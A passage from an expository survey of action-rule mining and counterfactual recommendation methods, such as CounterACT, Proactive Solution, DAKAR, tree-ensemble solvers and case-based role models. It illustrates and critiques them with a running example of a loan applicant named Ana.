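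One of the data sets, Monk1, is artificial, so the correct answer is known. A record has the desired outcome if *a*₁ equals *a*₂ or if *a*₅ is 1. For records with *a*₁ = 1, SCARI's example rule recommends changing both *a*₁ and *a*₂ to 3. This works, but changing only *a*₂ to 1 would be enough. Rule quality depends on how well the conditions separate the two classes and doesn't account for how few changes are needed to move from one to the other.

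Several action rules may apply to the same person and give conflicting advice. To resolve such conflicts, SCARI uses the boundaries in all its rules to divide the data into cells, then looks for a small set of changes that would move the person into cells with many desired and few undesired records. Sikora and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a patient with a temperature of 39 °C and pus on the tonsils, for whom the program recommends lowering the temperature to 37 °C or less and leaving the tonsils alone. A tablet could do that without curing the infection.

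To test the advice, the researchers changed the attribute values of new records as recommended and used a separate classifier, XGBoost, to predict the outcome. Following the single best rule led to the desired prediction for 50 to 70 per cent of records, depending on the settings. The cell method reached 86 per cent with the best settings, but needed an average of 2.85 changes. These success rates are too favourable for practical use because the researchers treated every attribute as changeable, including the patient's age and number of pregnancies in the diabetes data. The test also measures only whether a classifier would accept the altered record, which in Ana's case means approval rather than repayment.

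The newest Python package, *action-rules* (Sýkora and Kliegr, 2025), uses an algorithm called Action-Apriori. Ordinary Apriori builds combinations one condition at a time and drops any that match too few records. Action-Apriori also uses the lists of stable and flexible attributes and the minimum support and confidence during the search, so it can discard combinations that could never become half of an action rule. The user can set different minimums for the two halves. A lender with few defaulters, for example, could accept a small "before" group and still require a large "after" group. The package can also run on a graphics processor.

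### Recent uses

*LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning* applies the package to 2,000 Czech research papers that a jury had graded. A language model rated the abstracts for rigour, novelty and other qualities, and these ratings served as the attributes. To cut down the number of similar rules, the researchers kept only dominant ones, meaning rules whose uplift does not rise when one adds conditions. Uplift here is the expected rise in the share of good outcomes over the whole data set, provided that the change really causes the difference:

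uplift = (confidence of *r*₂ − (1 − confidence of *r*₁)) × (number of records matching the "if" part of *r*₁) / (number of records)

For Ana's rule this is (0.75 − 0.25) × 4/12, or 0.17, which means two more repaid loans among the twelve.

Among the chemistry papers, 71.4 per cent of those with medium rigour had a bad grade, with a support of 50, and 71.3 per cent of those with high rigour had a good one. The researchers put the uplift from moving from medium to high rigour at 15 per cent, or about 300 papers. But a support of 50 at 71.4 per cent means only 70 chemistry papers had medium rigour. The formula gives an uplift of 1.5 per cent, or about 30 papers.

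The authors suggest that a writer who gets such a rule could edit the abstract, for example to stress what is new in the work. That might raise the language model's rating, but it would not make the research more novel.

CounterACT, the system of Oueslati and colleagues, recommends software changes that should make bugs less likely. Each record is a piece of code, the outcome is whether it is buggy, and the attributes are measurements such as a class's size or the number of other classes it depends on. Without expert input, the program marks as flexible the 10 of 20 measurements that changed most between earlier releases. It divides each measurement into ranges, mines action rules and, if several fit a piece of code, picks the one that most resembles past changes to working code.

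The main test compares the advice with what programmers did next by calculating overlap, the share of measurements that fall inside the recommended range in the next release. In the paper's example, two of four measurements do, so the overlap is 50 per cent.

| | CounterACT | TimeLIME (best earlier method) |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between releases | 95% | 79% |
| Overlap between single code changes | 86% | 38% |

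Plain action-rule mining found no rules for five of the nine release data sets. Across releases, CounterACT had an F1 score of 88 per cent. This score combines the share of CounterACT's recommended changes that programmers made with the share of programmers' changes that it had recommended.

High overlap means that the advice resembles what programmers do anyway. A measurement counts as a match if the advice is to leave it alone and nobody changes it, which must happen often because half of the measurements are fixed in advance. Oueslati and colleagues also report an "improvement score" of 91 per cent as evidence that following the plans goes with fewer bugs. Their formula averages the overlaps, weighting each by the change in the file's number of bugs. A program with 95 per cent overlap on every file would therefore score 95 per cent even if overlap were unrelated to bugs. They acknowledge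 that they have not shown that CounterACT fixes more bugs than other methods, and that showing this would require asking programmers to follow the plans.

They came closer to that in a smaller experiment. They gave CodeLlama, a language model for programming, 40 randomly chosen bugs from the Kafka project, with and without CounterACT's plan. The corrected programs passed their tests for 28 bugs with the plan and 14 without it, and the 28 included all of the 14. Here somebody acted on the advice and checked the result, which the bank in 2000 did not do. But CodeLlama is much weaker than current coding models, so a plan such as "increase the number of parameters" may help less today.

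## Finding the cheapest change for one person from a rule set or decision tree

A program that mines action rules produces them in advance, and Ana then has to look for one that fits her. From 2002, other researchers built programs that start with one person whose predicted outcome is bad and search a learned model, such as a decision tree, for the most profitable or least costly change. Recourse researchers later took up nearly the same problem, but the early users were mostly companies trying to keep their customers.

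### From one leaf to a better one

In 2002 Ling, Chen and colleagues, in *Mining Optimal Actions for Profitable CRM*, presented a program called Proactive Solution (CRM stands for customer relationship management). It first builds a decision tree from past customers. Every customer falls into one final group of the tree, called a leaf, and the share of good outcomes in that leaf serves as the customer's own chance of a good outcome. The program then considers moving the customer to each of the other leaves. It looks up the price of every attribute change in a cost matrix and calculates

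net profit = profit from a good outcome × gain in probability − cost of the changes

It recommends the move with the highest net profit.

Suppose the lender's tree asks about age first and then, for the under-30s, about savings. A borrower who is certain to repay brings in 1,000, and getting Ana's savings up to the high level costs the lender 300, perhaps as a bonus on a savings account. (Both amounts are invented.)

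| Leaf | Repaid | Gain for Ana | Cost | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30, low savings (Ana's leaf) | 1 of 4 | – | – | – |
| Under 30, high savings | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | 300 | 200 |
| 30 or over | 3 of 4 | 0.50 | infinite | minus infinity |

The advice is for Ana to raise her savings, for a net profit of 200. The tree could just as well have split the under-30s by debt, since the same four borrowers have high savings and low debt. The advice would then have been to pay off debt, and Ana would not know that it depended on a tie.

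The 200 is also unreliable because each leaf contains only four borrowers. Yang, Yin and colleagues, in *Postprocessing Decision Trees to Extract Actionable Knowledge*, use a Laplace correction, which adds one imaginary good outcome and one bad one to every leaf so that small leaves don't give extreme probabilities. This changes Ana's two chances from 0.25 and 0.75 to 0.33 and 0.67, and reduces the net profit to 33. Proactive Solution also reports a margin of error for each recommendation. Ling and colleagues don't give their formula, but the usual approximation for a difference between two proportions gives Ana a margin of about 600 either way.

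The net-profit formula suits customer loyalty better than lending because it values a bad outcome at zero, while a default can lose a lot of money. With the payoffs from the guarantor example, where a default costs 4,000, a loan to someone with a 0.75 chance of repaying still loses the lender 250 on average. The lender would be spending 300 to turn a very bad loan into a slightly bad one, when it could refuse Ana at no cost. If she already had the loan, the 300 would be well spent.

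Ling and colleagues give the example of a bank customer called Jack, who has a low service level and a low mortgage rate. The tree gives him a 20 per cent chance of staying. Women with the same service level have a 90 per cent chance, but Jack can't move to their leaf. Raising his service level would move him to a leaf with an 80 per cent chance. The change costs $200 and the bank makes $1,000 if he stays, so the net profit is $400. Raising his mortgage rate as well would move him to a leaf with a 50 per cent chance and a net profit of $50.

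The 80 per cent leaf isn't split by sex, though, so its figure is an average over men and women. If most of its customers are women, who tend to stay even with poor service, Jack's chance of staying could be well below 80 per cent. A tree learner would probably have split the leaf by sex if enough men in it had left, but it might not have if the leaf contained few men.

Ling and colleagues accept that exact costs are hard to get, so they let users enter an average and a deviation instead. They add that exact amounts don't matter much because all costs are relative, but that is true only if the profit is on the same scale. If moving Ana really cost 600, it would be best to change nothing.

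### Several trees for one customer

Stable attributes block moves, as age does for Ana and sex for Jack. Leaving them out of the tree would allow more moves but make the probability estimates worse. Without age, the lender's tree has a low-savings leaf, where 4 of 8 people repaid, and a high-savings leaf, where 3 of 4 did. Ana's chance would go from 0.50 to 0.75, a gain worth 250, so at a cost of 300 the program would recommend nothing. The tree with age is better for her because it compares her with other people under 30.

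Proactive Solution therefore builds several trees, each using all the flexible attributes and a different subset of the stable ones. For each customer, it uses the tree whose recommendation has the highest predicted net profit. Ling and colleagues report that this often doubles total net profit compared with a single tree.

That total is a prediction by the trees, and the highest of several uncertain predictions tends to be too high. In the lender's table, for example, the tree that includes age has no better leaf for a borrower over 30 with low savings. If raising savings cost 200, the tree without age would predict a net profit of 50, so the program would follow that tree and recommend saving. But the predicted gain comes entirely from borrowers under 30. The table has no older borrowers with high savings, and three of the four older borrowers with low savings repaid.

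A financial firm applied Proactive Solution to data with about 100 attributes to get customers to buy more of its products, and total spending rose substantially compared with a control group. This is a better kind of test than most of the older methods had. But Ling and colleagues give no figures and don't explain how they chose the control group, so a reader can't tell how much of the increase came from the advice. They warn that the recommended actions reflect correlations and that an expert should review them first.

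### A few offers for many customers

Proactive Solution can recommend a different combination of changes to every customer. A firm with three account managers can't carry that out, so in 2003 Yang and colleagues asked how to serve everyone with only a few campaigns. Yang, Yin and colleagues returned to the subject in a 2007 journal article, *Extracting Actionable Knowledge from Decision Trees*.

In what they call the bounded segmentation problem, the firm picks *k* action sets, and each customer gets whichever of the *k* brings the most profit. An action set is the combination of changes that leads to one particular leaf. The program first works out what each action set would earn from each group of customers. For the lender the results might look like this, with invented profits:

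| Borrowers | Offer X | Offer Y | Offer Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
| Group 3 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Group 4 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

If the lender can afford two offers, a greedy program takes X first, because it earns 120 by itself, and then adds Y or Z for another 50, making 170. Checking every pair shows that Y and Z together earn 200. Yang and colleagues prove that the greedy choice earns at least 1 − (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the best possible total, where *k* is the number of offers. This is 75 per cent for two offers and never falls below about 63 per cent for any number.

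Checking every combination is exact but slow. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is both exact and fast on every large case. On the insurance data that Yang and colleagues used, the tree gave 66 possible action sets, which form 2,145 pairs but almost 9 million groups of five.

Those data came from a Canadian insurer and covered over 25,000 customers who had stayed or left. About 20 of the more than 60 attributes were flexible. The tree had 153 leaves, and the researchers tested the two programs on about 300 customers. The greedy program took around 0.2 seconds however many action sets it chose. When choosing two or three sets, it picked one that differed from the exact program's choices, and when choosing four or five, it picked the same sets. Going from two sets to five raised the predicted profit by no more than about 7 per cent, so this insurer could have run two campaigns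 and given up very little predicted profit.

Yang and colleagues also tried limiting the number of *attributes* the firm may change, with any combination of them allowed for each customer. The greedy program and the exact one chose the same attributes each time:

| Attributes allowed | Predicted profit | Greedy time (seconds) | Exact time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,900 | 0.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 8,310 | 1.1 | 14.9 |
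| 4 | 14,700 | 4.1 | 84.3 |

The fourth attribute added 6,390 to the profit and the third only 2,410, so some attributes are worth more in combination. The greedy method considers attributes one at a time, so two that raise profit only together may both look useless. The 63 per cent guarantee covers the choice of action sets, not this version.

These profits are estimates based on the tree's probabilities, not money the insurer earned. The researchers trained the tree on a sample with equal numbers of stayers and leavers because one group was much larger in the original data. If nine in ten customers were of one kind, a probability gain of 0.50 in the balanced sample would correspond to a gain of about 0.21 among actual customers. Unless someone converts the probabilities back, the program will spend money on customers who aren't worth it.

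### Weighing all the rules at once

A decision tree puts each person in exactly one leaf, so only one rule counts for or against a change. DAKAR, first published in 2005 and described more fully by Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues, uses every rule in a set, including rules that contradict each other.

DAKAR first compares the person with each rule for the desired outcome and lists the differences as candidate changes. Suppose the lender has five rules, each with a confidence of 0.75. Borrowers under 30 repay if they have high savings or if they have low debt, and default if they have low savings or if they have high debt. Borrowers aged 30 or over repay. For Ana, the candidates are high savings, low debt and being 30.

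The program then scores each change, and each combination, by looking at where it would leave her:

quality = total confidence of the rules for the desired outcome that match − total confidence of the rules against it that match

| Change | Rules for repayment | Rules for default | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 | −1.50 |
| High savings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Low debt | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| High savings and low debt | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
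| Being 30 or over | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |

A heavy weight on age puts the last change beyond the distance limit. Of the remaining options, making both changes is clearly the best. Support and confidence didn't distinguish between the three action rules for Ana, and the tree's recommendation would have been to save and ignore the debt. DAKAR does better here because the high-debt rule still lowers her score if she only saves. But the score is not a probability. The two repayment rules describe the same four borrowers, so the 1.50 counts them twice.

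DAKAR builds up combinations with a beam search, as the subgroup program SD does. At each step it discards those that contradict themselves or exceed the distance limit, and keeps the few with the highest quality (five in the tests). It ranks the remaining changes by quality rather than distance, so the top recommendation isn't necessarily the smallest change that would work. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues considered combining quality and distance into one profit figure, as Ling and colleagues do, but thought it hard to define and preferred to show the user a list.

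The score can miss an opposing rule when a recommendation is a range. In one of the paper's examples, a patient weighs 70 kilograms and takes no medicine. One rule classifies people between 50 and 80 kilograms as healthy, and another classifies people between 65 and 120 who take no medicine as ill. DAKAR can recommend a weight from 50 to just under 70. The score counts a rule only if the rule covers the whole recommended range, so it leaves out the illness rule. The patient could follow the advice by losing 3 kilograms and still match that rule. Counting every opposing rule that overlaps with the range would fix this, but it would also reject some good advice.

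### Testing the advice on a simulator

The pesticide study is unusual because the researchers could check what happened after a change. They used a simulator that takes the farming, soil and climate around a stream and returns a pollution class from 0 (none) to 4. They applied DAKAR's recommendations for 150 polluted cases in the simulator and counted a recommendation as a success if the class went down.

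In the badly polluted case where the two best recommendations differed only by a hedge, the quality was 1.50 with the hedge, at a distance of 0.005, and 1.35 without it, at a distance of 0.002. In the simulator, the version with the hedge improved the stream by two classes and the version without it by only one. The quality scores rank the two correctly, but the small gap between them, set against the extra distance, gives little idea of how much better the first one is.

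Another case, in class 3, shows why the user should check the sign of the score. The top recommendation, planting a hedge, had a quality of 0.64 and improved the stream by one class. The second, planting a hedge and spraying later, had a quality of −0.56 and made the stream one class worse. It was listed only because DAKAR fills all five places. The researchers saw a use for such entries, since the two together give the sensible advice to plant the hedge without changing when to spray.

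They then compared sets of 19, 35 and 63 rules, and found that the more redundant sets gave more successful advice. The success rate ranged from roughly 65 to 100 per cent, depending on the rule set and the distance limit. Three different rule learners produced the same pattern, although the researchers assumed rather than measured which one produced the most redundant rules.

Ana's table suggests a reason. If the lender had pruned the two rules about debt as redundant, saving alone would have scored 0.75 and DAKAR would have had no basis for mentioning her debt. The larger sets also offer more candidate changes, and the study doesn't separate the two effects. Either way, the result is an argument against pruning rules before looking for actions, which Liu, Hsu and Ma's method does.

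The simulator tests recommendations much better than a second classifier does, because it calculates what a hedge or an earlier spraying date would do to the stream. But the researchers learned the rules from data produced by the same simulator, so the test shows that DAKAR can recover what the simulator contains. Real streams may behave differently, and there is no simulator for Ana's case.

### Many trees at once

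By the 2010s many firms had replaced single trees with ensembles of a hundred or more, such as random forests. *Extracting optimal actionable plans from additive tree models* (Lu, Cui and colleagues, 2017) describes a large phone company that used a random forest with more than 200 attributes to predict which customers would leave. The company could phone customers, send coupons or offer free data, and wanted to know what would work for each one. A list of the forest's most important attributes wouldn't show this, because a customer who travels cares about roaming charges and one who watches videos cares about data.

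Finding a better leaf in one tree is easy, because the program can check them all. In a forest, a change that wins over one tree may do nothing for the others. Take an invented forest of three trees that approves a loan if at least two of them vote for it:

- One tree votes yes if savings are at least 5 thousand.
- Another votes yes if debt is below 10 thousand.
- The last votes yes if the applicant is 30 or over, or has savings of at least 4 thousand.

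Ana, with savings of 3 and debt of 12, gets no votes. The cheapest way to win one vote is to save another 1 thousand, but the forest would still refuse her. Cutting her debt to 9 also wins only one vote. Making both changes would get her accepted, but the cheapest change that would is saving another 2 thousand.

With three trees, one can find the cheapest change by hand. A forest of 100 trees with five levels of questions contains up to 3,100 questions. Spread evenly over ten attributes, these divide the space of possible applicants into as many as 8.5 × 10²⁴ cells. Cui, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal action extraction for random forests and boosted trees*, proved that finding the cheapest change is NP-hard. Lu and colleagues give a short proof for their own version of the problem, in which each tree stands for one combination of conditions and the question is whether *m* of the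 combinations can hold at the same time. All the actions in this proof have zero cost, so finding any change that works is already hard.

Cui and colleagues wrote the problem as an integer linear programme, a set of linear conditions on whole-number variables, and found that standard software could solve it efficiently. A simple version looks like this:

minimise Σᵢ Σₘ *c*ᵢₘ *x*ᵢₘ

subject to

- Σₘ *x*ᵢₘ = 1 for every attribute *i*
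- Σₗ *z*ₜₗ = 1 for every tree *t*
- *z*ₜₗ ≤ the sum of *x*ᵢₘ over the intervals *m* that leaf *l* allows, for every attribute *i* that the tree asks about on the way to *l*
- Σₜ Σₗ *w*ₜ *p*ₜₗ *z*ₜₗ ≥ the cut-off for approval

The variable *x*ᵢₘ is 1 if attribute *i* ends up in interval *m*, and *c*ᵢₘ is the cost of getting there. In the three-tree forest, Ana's savings have three intervals, with costs of 0, 1 and 2 thousand. The variable *z*ₜₗ is 1 if she lands in leaf *l* of tree *t*. That leaf's score for approval is *p*ₜₗ, and the tree's weight is *w*ₜ. The conditions put her in one interval per attribute and one leaf per tree, and ensure that the leaves fit the intervals. The forest treats all values in an interval alike, so splitting values into intervals loses nothing. Removing every age interval except her own stops the program from changing her age.

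Lu and colleagues return to maximising net profit, but add a minimum probability that the plan must reach. Minimising cost takes Ana just over the approval threshold, while maximising profit may take her well past it or recommend nothing, even if she could get approval. Lu and colleagues also let one action change several attributes for a single price, which suits a step such as merging two debts better than separate prices do. They search through sequences of actions on credit and banking data, using an exact method and a faster approximate one. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving data-driven actionability by combining learning and planning*, instead treat the task as a planning problem and solve it with software for logical formulas.

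### What exact solvers can do now

Exact answers for forests no longer take long to compute. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) compared four exact methods on ten data sets, giving each up to 15 minutes per question. The paper's own method, CPCF, uses constraint programming, which narrows down the possible values of each variable until one solution is left. The main competing method was OCEAN, which uses integer programming and comes from *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (Parmentier and Vidal, 2021).

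With 100 trees of depth five, CPCF and OCEAN each proved that they had found the cheapest change for more than 99 per cent of the questions. When the trees vote with probabilities, CPCF's median time ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across data sets, and OCEAN's from 5.8 to 61.9. When each tree casts one plain vote, the fastest was a 2025 method by Raevskaya and Lehtonen that translates the problem into logical clauses, but it slowed down badly when the votes were probabilities. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, agrees on which method suits which kind of forest.

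For a lender with many applicants, there is a way to do most of the work in advance. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, convert the whole forest into boxes within which its decision is constant. For each applicant the program then looks up the nearest box with the desired decision. They compared this with OCEAN and with four methods that don't guarantee the cheapest change. On a credit-risk data set, with 100 trees, the results for 1,000 questions were:

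| Method | How it searches | Seconds, after set-up | No working change found | Distance compared with the cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual maps | nearest box | 18 | 0% | 1.0 |
| OCEAN | integer programme | 1,273 | 0% | 1.0 |
| LIRE | only boxes that contain past records | 24 | 0% | 1.3 |
| EECE | leaves of single trees, plus LIRE's boxes | 64 | 0% | 1.3 |
| DiCE | random sampling | 1,885 | 17% | 1.3 |
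| Feature Tweaking | leaves of single trees | 732 | 63% | 1.0 |

Feature Tweaking looks good in the last column only because that column excludes its failures. It looks for a change that flips one tree, which may not flip enough of the others, as in the three-tree example. On a breast-cancer data set it failed for 93 per cent of the questions. DiCE had the worst average distance on any data set, at 4.8 times the minimum. At that rate, Ana would be told to save another 9.6 thousand when 2 thousand would be enough.

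Setting up the maps took under a second on the credit data but more than nine minutes on the breast-cancer data, and almost two hours with 1,000 deeper trees. A version that stops after a million boxes cut the two hours to three minutes and still proved every answer optimal.

LIRE's extra distance has some benefit, because LIRE only recommends positions in boxes that contain at least one real record. The exact methods have no such restriction unless the user adds one, so the cheapest change can lead to an unusual position. In the ten-data-set comparison, the researchers called a position implausible if it was flagged by an outlier detector set to flag a tenth of the training records. CPCF's cheapest changes were plausible for 96 per cent of the questions on one data set but only 18 per cent on another. On the German credit data the figure was 68 per cent, so about one recommendation in three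 would have sent the applicant to a position unlike those of most past borrowers. Requiring plausible answers raised the median times to between 9 and 43 seconds.

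## Copying the nearest case with the desired outcome

The smallest change that an exact solver finds may leave Ana with a combination of savings and debt that no past borrower has had. Copying a borrower who repaid avoids this problem, since at least one person has had that combination.

Copying the nearest case comes from case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by finding a similar old one and adapting its solution. For example, a mechanic who hears a familiar rattle might check for a loose bracket because that was the cause last time. The usual cycle has four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it doesn't fit, and retain the result for later. The method requires a stock of cases and a way to measure how similar two of them are, but no rules or trees.

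Yang and Cheng (2002), in *Mining Case Bases for Action Recommendation*, applied the idea to customers. As Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues describe the method, a program collects a case base of people with the desired outcome, whom Yang and Cheng call role models. For each person with the undesired outcome, it finds the nearest role model and recommends changing what differs between the two. The nearest role model is the one with the lowest cost to reach, and the user sets the cost of each change by hand.

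A closely related paper, Yang's *Towards Statistical Planning for Marketing Strategies*, shows how naive such advice can be. In its example, a bank has refused a loan to Steve, who earns $40,000, owns one car and has no mortgage. Steve can copy John by raising his salary to $50,000 and getting a second car, or copy Mary by taking out a $300,000 mortgage. A higher salary would help him repay a loan, but a second car or a mortgage would add expenses. John and Mary could probably afford theirs because their finances were already good.

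### Which people to copy

Using every good record as the case base gives the advice that requires the smallest change, but Yang thought this too slow for a company with millions of customers. One alternative is to group the good records into a number of clusters chosen by the user and keep only the centres. Yang's program uses K-means, whose centres are averages, so they may not match any real person. For example, the four young borrowers who repaid have average savings of 8 and average debt of 7.75, and nobody in the lender's table has that combination. The version that Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues describe uses k-medoids, which picks an actual record as the centre of each cluster.

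Another alternative uses a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap on either side. The records closest to the boundary are its support vectors, and the good ones become the case base. They lie near the bad records, so copying them takes relatively small changes. Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues point out that a new customer may be far from the bad records used to train the program.

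Yang compared the case bases on three data sets by the total cost of moving every bad record to its nearest case. Two of the data sets were artificial, one with the good and bad records far apart and one where both classes had the same average position. The third was a German credit data set with 700 good borrowers and 300 bad ones.

| Case base | Classes far apart: cost (seconds) | Same average: cost (seconds) | German credit: cost (seconds) |
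|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cluster centres | 1,934 (1.3) | 259 (1.3) | 1,211 (3.3) |
| 100 cluster centres | 1,421 (13.8) | 102 (12.0) | 1,061 (14.9) |
| Support vectors | 1,226 (0.9) | 59 (25.6) | 935 (18.8) |
| All good records | 1,220 (7.0) | 57 (8.5) | 935 (17.5) |

When the classes were far apart, using three support vectors worked nearly as well as using all the good records and took an eighth of the time. On the credit data, all 700 good borrowers became support vectors, so the method saved no time. Using a hundred cluster centres took longer than using the full set on both artificial data sets and gave higher-cost recommendations.

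The cost column doesn't measure whether a move would help. Costs are lowest where the two classes have the same average position, and a move there probably does little to improve anyone's chances. A large case base also contains more lucky exceptions, and the lowest-cost case to copy may well be one of them.

The lender's table has such an exception in record 4, a borrower who repaid with savings of 4 and debt of 12, while borrowers with similar savings and debt defaulted. A linear support vector machine can separate the eight young borrowers without a mistake, but only by predicting repayment when 2 × savings + debt is above 19.5, which makes more debt count in a borrower's favour. Its good support vectors are records 4 and 6.

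Building a case base from cluster centres is faster on large databases than building one from support vectors. *Case Mining from Large Databases* (Yang and Cheng, 2003) reports that, with 10,000 artificial records, the build took 95.8 seconds using 50 cluster centres and 3,834.9 seconds using support vectors. With 100,000 records, clustering took 32 minutes, and the support vector machine had produced no result after seven hours. These tests ran on a one-gigahertz PC. A direct search for the nearest record among tens of thousands now takes milliseconds, so there is less reason to condense the data.

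### The cheapest role model or a safer one

Yang and Cheng had two rules for choosing a role model. MinCost picks the cheapest. MaxRank also considers how many people near the role model had the good outcome, and picks the case *t* with the highest

rank(*x*, *t*) = *p*(+ | *t*) − cost(*x*, *t*) / maxCost

Here *x* is the person seeking advice, *p*(+ | *t*) is the share of good outcomes around *t*, and maxCost is the highest cost of reaching any case in the case base. The formula does not specify how large an area around *t* to use when calculating the share.

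The cost for Ana is the change in her savings plus the change in her debt, in thousands. Only under-30s who repaid can be role models. The local share for each role model covers that person and the two under-30s nearest to them.

| Role model | Savings | Debt | Cost | Local share | Rank | Lender's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record 4 | 4 | 12 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.28 | −1 |
| Record 6 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 2/3 | 0.32 | 3 |
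| Record 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 2/3 | 0.22 | 4.5 |
| Record 8 | 15 | 4 | 20 | 3/3 | 0.00 | 14 |

MinCost picks record 4 and recommends that Ana save another thousand. Both of record 4's neighbours defaulted, and the lender would still refuse her if she saved that much. MaxRank picks record 6, with savings of 6 and debt of 8, and the lender would approve her at those values.

The margin is small, though, and it depends on record 8. If the highest cost in the case base were below 18, record 4 would win under MaxRank too. If the case base held only the two support vectors, records 4 and 6, the maximum cost would be 7, and the ranks would be 0.19 for record 4 and −0.33 for record 6. So the richest borrower in the case base can determine Ana's advice without being a sensible model for her. The formula also subtracts as much for the maximum cost as it adds for certain success, for no particular reason.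 Ling and colleagues' net profit needs more inputs, but it measures both the benefit of success and the cost of the changes in money.

Salleb-Aouissi and colleagues report that MaxRank gave better plans than MinCost in Yang and Cheng's experiments. The experiments used artificial data and existing data sets, so no customer had acted on the advice.

### Learning from what a company did

A role model gives a customer a target position but not the actions needed to reach it. Yang and Cheng next used a second table, a log of past marketing actions with each customer's position before and after. The log can replace the influence table that an expert would otherwise fill in.

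In *Planning for Marketing Campaigns*, Yang and Cheng (2002) sort customers into a limited number of states, such as "under 30 with low savings". They use a classifier to estimate the chance of a good outcome in each state, and the log to estimate the chance that an action moves a customer from one state to another. Their program, MPlan, looks for a low-cost sequence of actions that gives everyone starting in the same state a good enough chance of success. To save time, it considers only sequences that are common in the log.

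*Case Mining from Large Databases* attaches such plans to typical *unsuccessful* customers, so a new customer gets a plan designed for someone in the same position.

The value of a plan, as Yang and Cheng define it in *Mining Plans for Customer-Class Transformation*, is

*U*(*s*, *P*) = Σ *p*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*₁) × *U*(*s*′, *P*′) − cost(*a*₁)

where *s* is the present state, *a*₁ is the first action, *s*′ is a state it may lead to and *P*′ is the rest of the plan. When no actions remain, the value is the chance of a good outcome multiplied by a fixed reward.

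Suppose the lender once offered a savings plan to ten people in Ana's group, and four of them reached high savings. The chance of repayment after an offer is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45. If a repaid loan is worth 1,000 and an offer costs 50, the plan is worth 400, compared with 250 for doing nothing.

The figure of 250 rests on the assumption that people who get no offer stay where they are. If three in ten of them would have built up savings anyway, doing nothing would also be worth 400, and the offer would gain the lender nothing. The lender can check this from a log only if the log includes customers it left alone.

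Real logs were hard to obtain, so Yang and Cheng simulated them. They generated 70,000 artificial customers who had the bad outcome, and a program applied four kinds of action to each customer until the customer switched to the good outcome or reached a limit on the number of actions. They then tried MPlan on another 100,000 artificial customers. In one setting, it converted the most customers when it ignored sequences that occurred fewer than 100 times. AUPlan, the program in *Mining Plans for Customer-Class Transformation*, achieved about 80 per cent of the value that an exhaustive search found. A planner based on Q-learning, which learns the long-run value of each action, achieved less than 60 per cent and took longer.

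The simulator chose each customer's actions at random, which made its logs much better evidence than a real company's would be. A real sales team phones the people it expects to say yes, so its log makes phone calls look more effective than they are. Even a biased log like this is better evidence for advice than a table of attributes, because it records what someone did and what followed.

### The nearest unlike neighbour

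Researchers who explain classifiers' decisions use the same idea, calling the most similar record on the other side of the decision a nearest unlike neighbour. Definitions of "the other side" differ in a way that matters for Ana.

- *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) uses the nearest training record whose *label* differs from the classifier's decision, on the grounds that a real record is always realistic. Among the under-30s, that is record 4, who repaid but whom the lender would refuse.
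- *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) uses the nearest record for which the classifier's *prediction* differs. That is record 5, with savings of 5 and debt of 9, whom the lender would approve but who defaulted.

Ana would not get the loan if she copied the first case, and the second case is a borrower who defaulted. Requiring both the right outcome and the right prediction leads to record 6, which MaxRank also selected.

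### Borrowing a pattern of differences

A neighbour may differ from the applicant in so many ways that the advice is useless. Keane and Smyth (2020), in *Good Counterfactuals and Where to Find Them*, call a counterfactual "good" if it differs in no more than two attributes. They based this maximum on research into how people learn categories and had not tested it on people who receive explanations. In their example, an app tells a man who has had six drinks in an hour that he is over the limit for driving. Another man of the same weight who had the same drinks over an hour and a half was under the limit, which suggests waiting 30 minutes.

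In nearly all of 20 well-known data sets, fewer than 1 per cent of pairs of records from different classes differed in two attributes or fewer. In both credit data sets, 99.9 per cent of such pairs differed in five or more.

Counting good pairs makes good counterfactuals look rarer than they are, because a person needs only one good match among thousands of possible pairs. In a data set on abalone shellfish, the share of good pairs rounds to 0 per cent, but just over 20 per cent of the records have a good match if values within 2 per cent of each other count as equal. At that rate, most people would still have no good match, and good matches become rarer as a lender adds columns to its data.

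Keane and Smyth's solution is to reuse the pattern of a good pair. The program finds the pair whose first member is most like the applicant and notes which attributes differ between its members. It gives the applicant the second member's values for those attributes, leaves the rest unchanged, and checks whether the classifier now gives the desired outcome. If not, the program tries values from other records with that outcome, starting with the one most like the applicant.

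The defaulter most similar to Ana is record 2, and the young repayer closest to record 2 is record 4. Copying record 4's values gives her savings of 4 and debt of 12, which the classifier rejects. The next nearest repayer is record 6, whose values it accepts. Checking with the classifier therefore excludes record 4, the lucky exception, without MaxRank.

On five data sets, only about 11 per cent of records already had a good counterfactual. Reusing patterns raised this to about 40 per cent, and trying other neighbours' values raised it to just under 94 per cent. On average, the new counterfactuals were no farther away than the natural ones, provided the program kept the closer result whenever both steps produced one. These figures show that a classifier would accept the altered record, but Keane and Smyth say that user tests are needed to learn whether a person would find the advice useful.

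### Mixing the applicant with the neighbour

*NICE* (Brughmans, Leyman and Martens, 2021) starts with the applicant's nearest unlike neighbour, the closest record that has the desired outcome in the data and that the classifier predicts correctly. It copies the neighbour's values into the applicant's record one at a time, each time choosing the value that helps most, and stops as soon as the decision changes. One version measures help by the gain in the classifier's score, and another by the gain per unit of distance. A third also favours records that look typical, as measured by an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and rebuild ordinary records and rebuilds unusual ones poorly.

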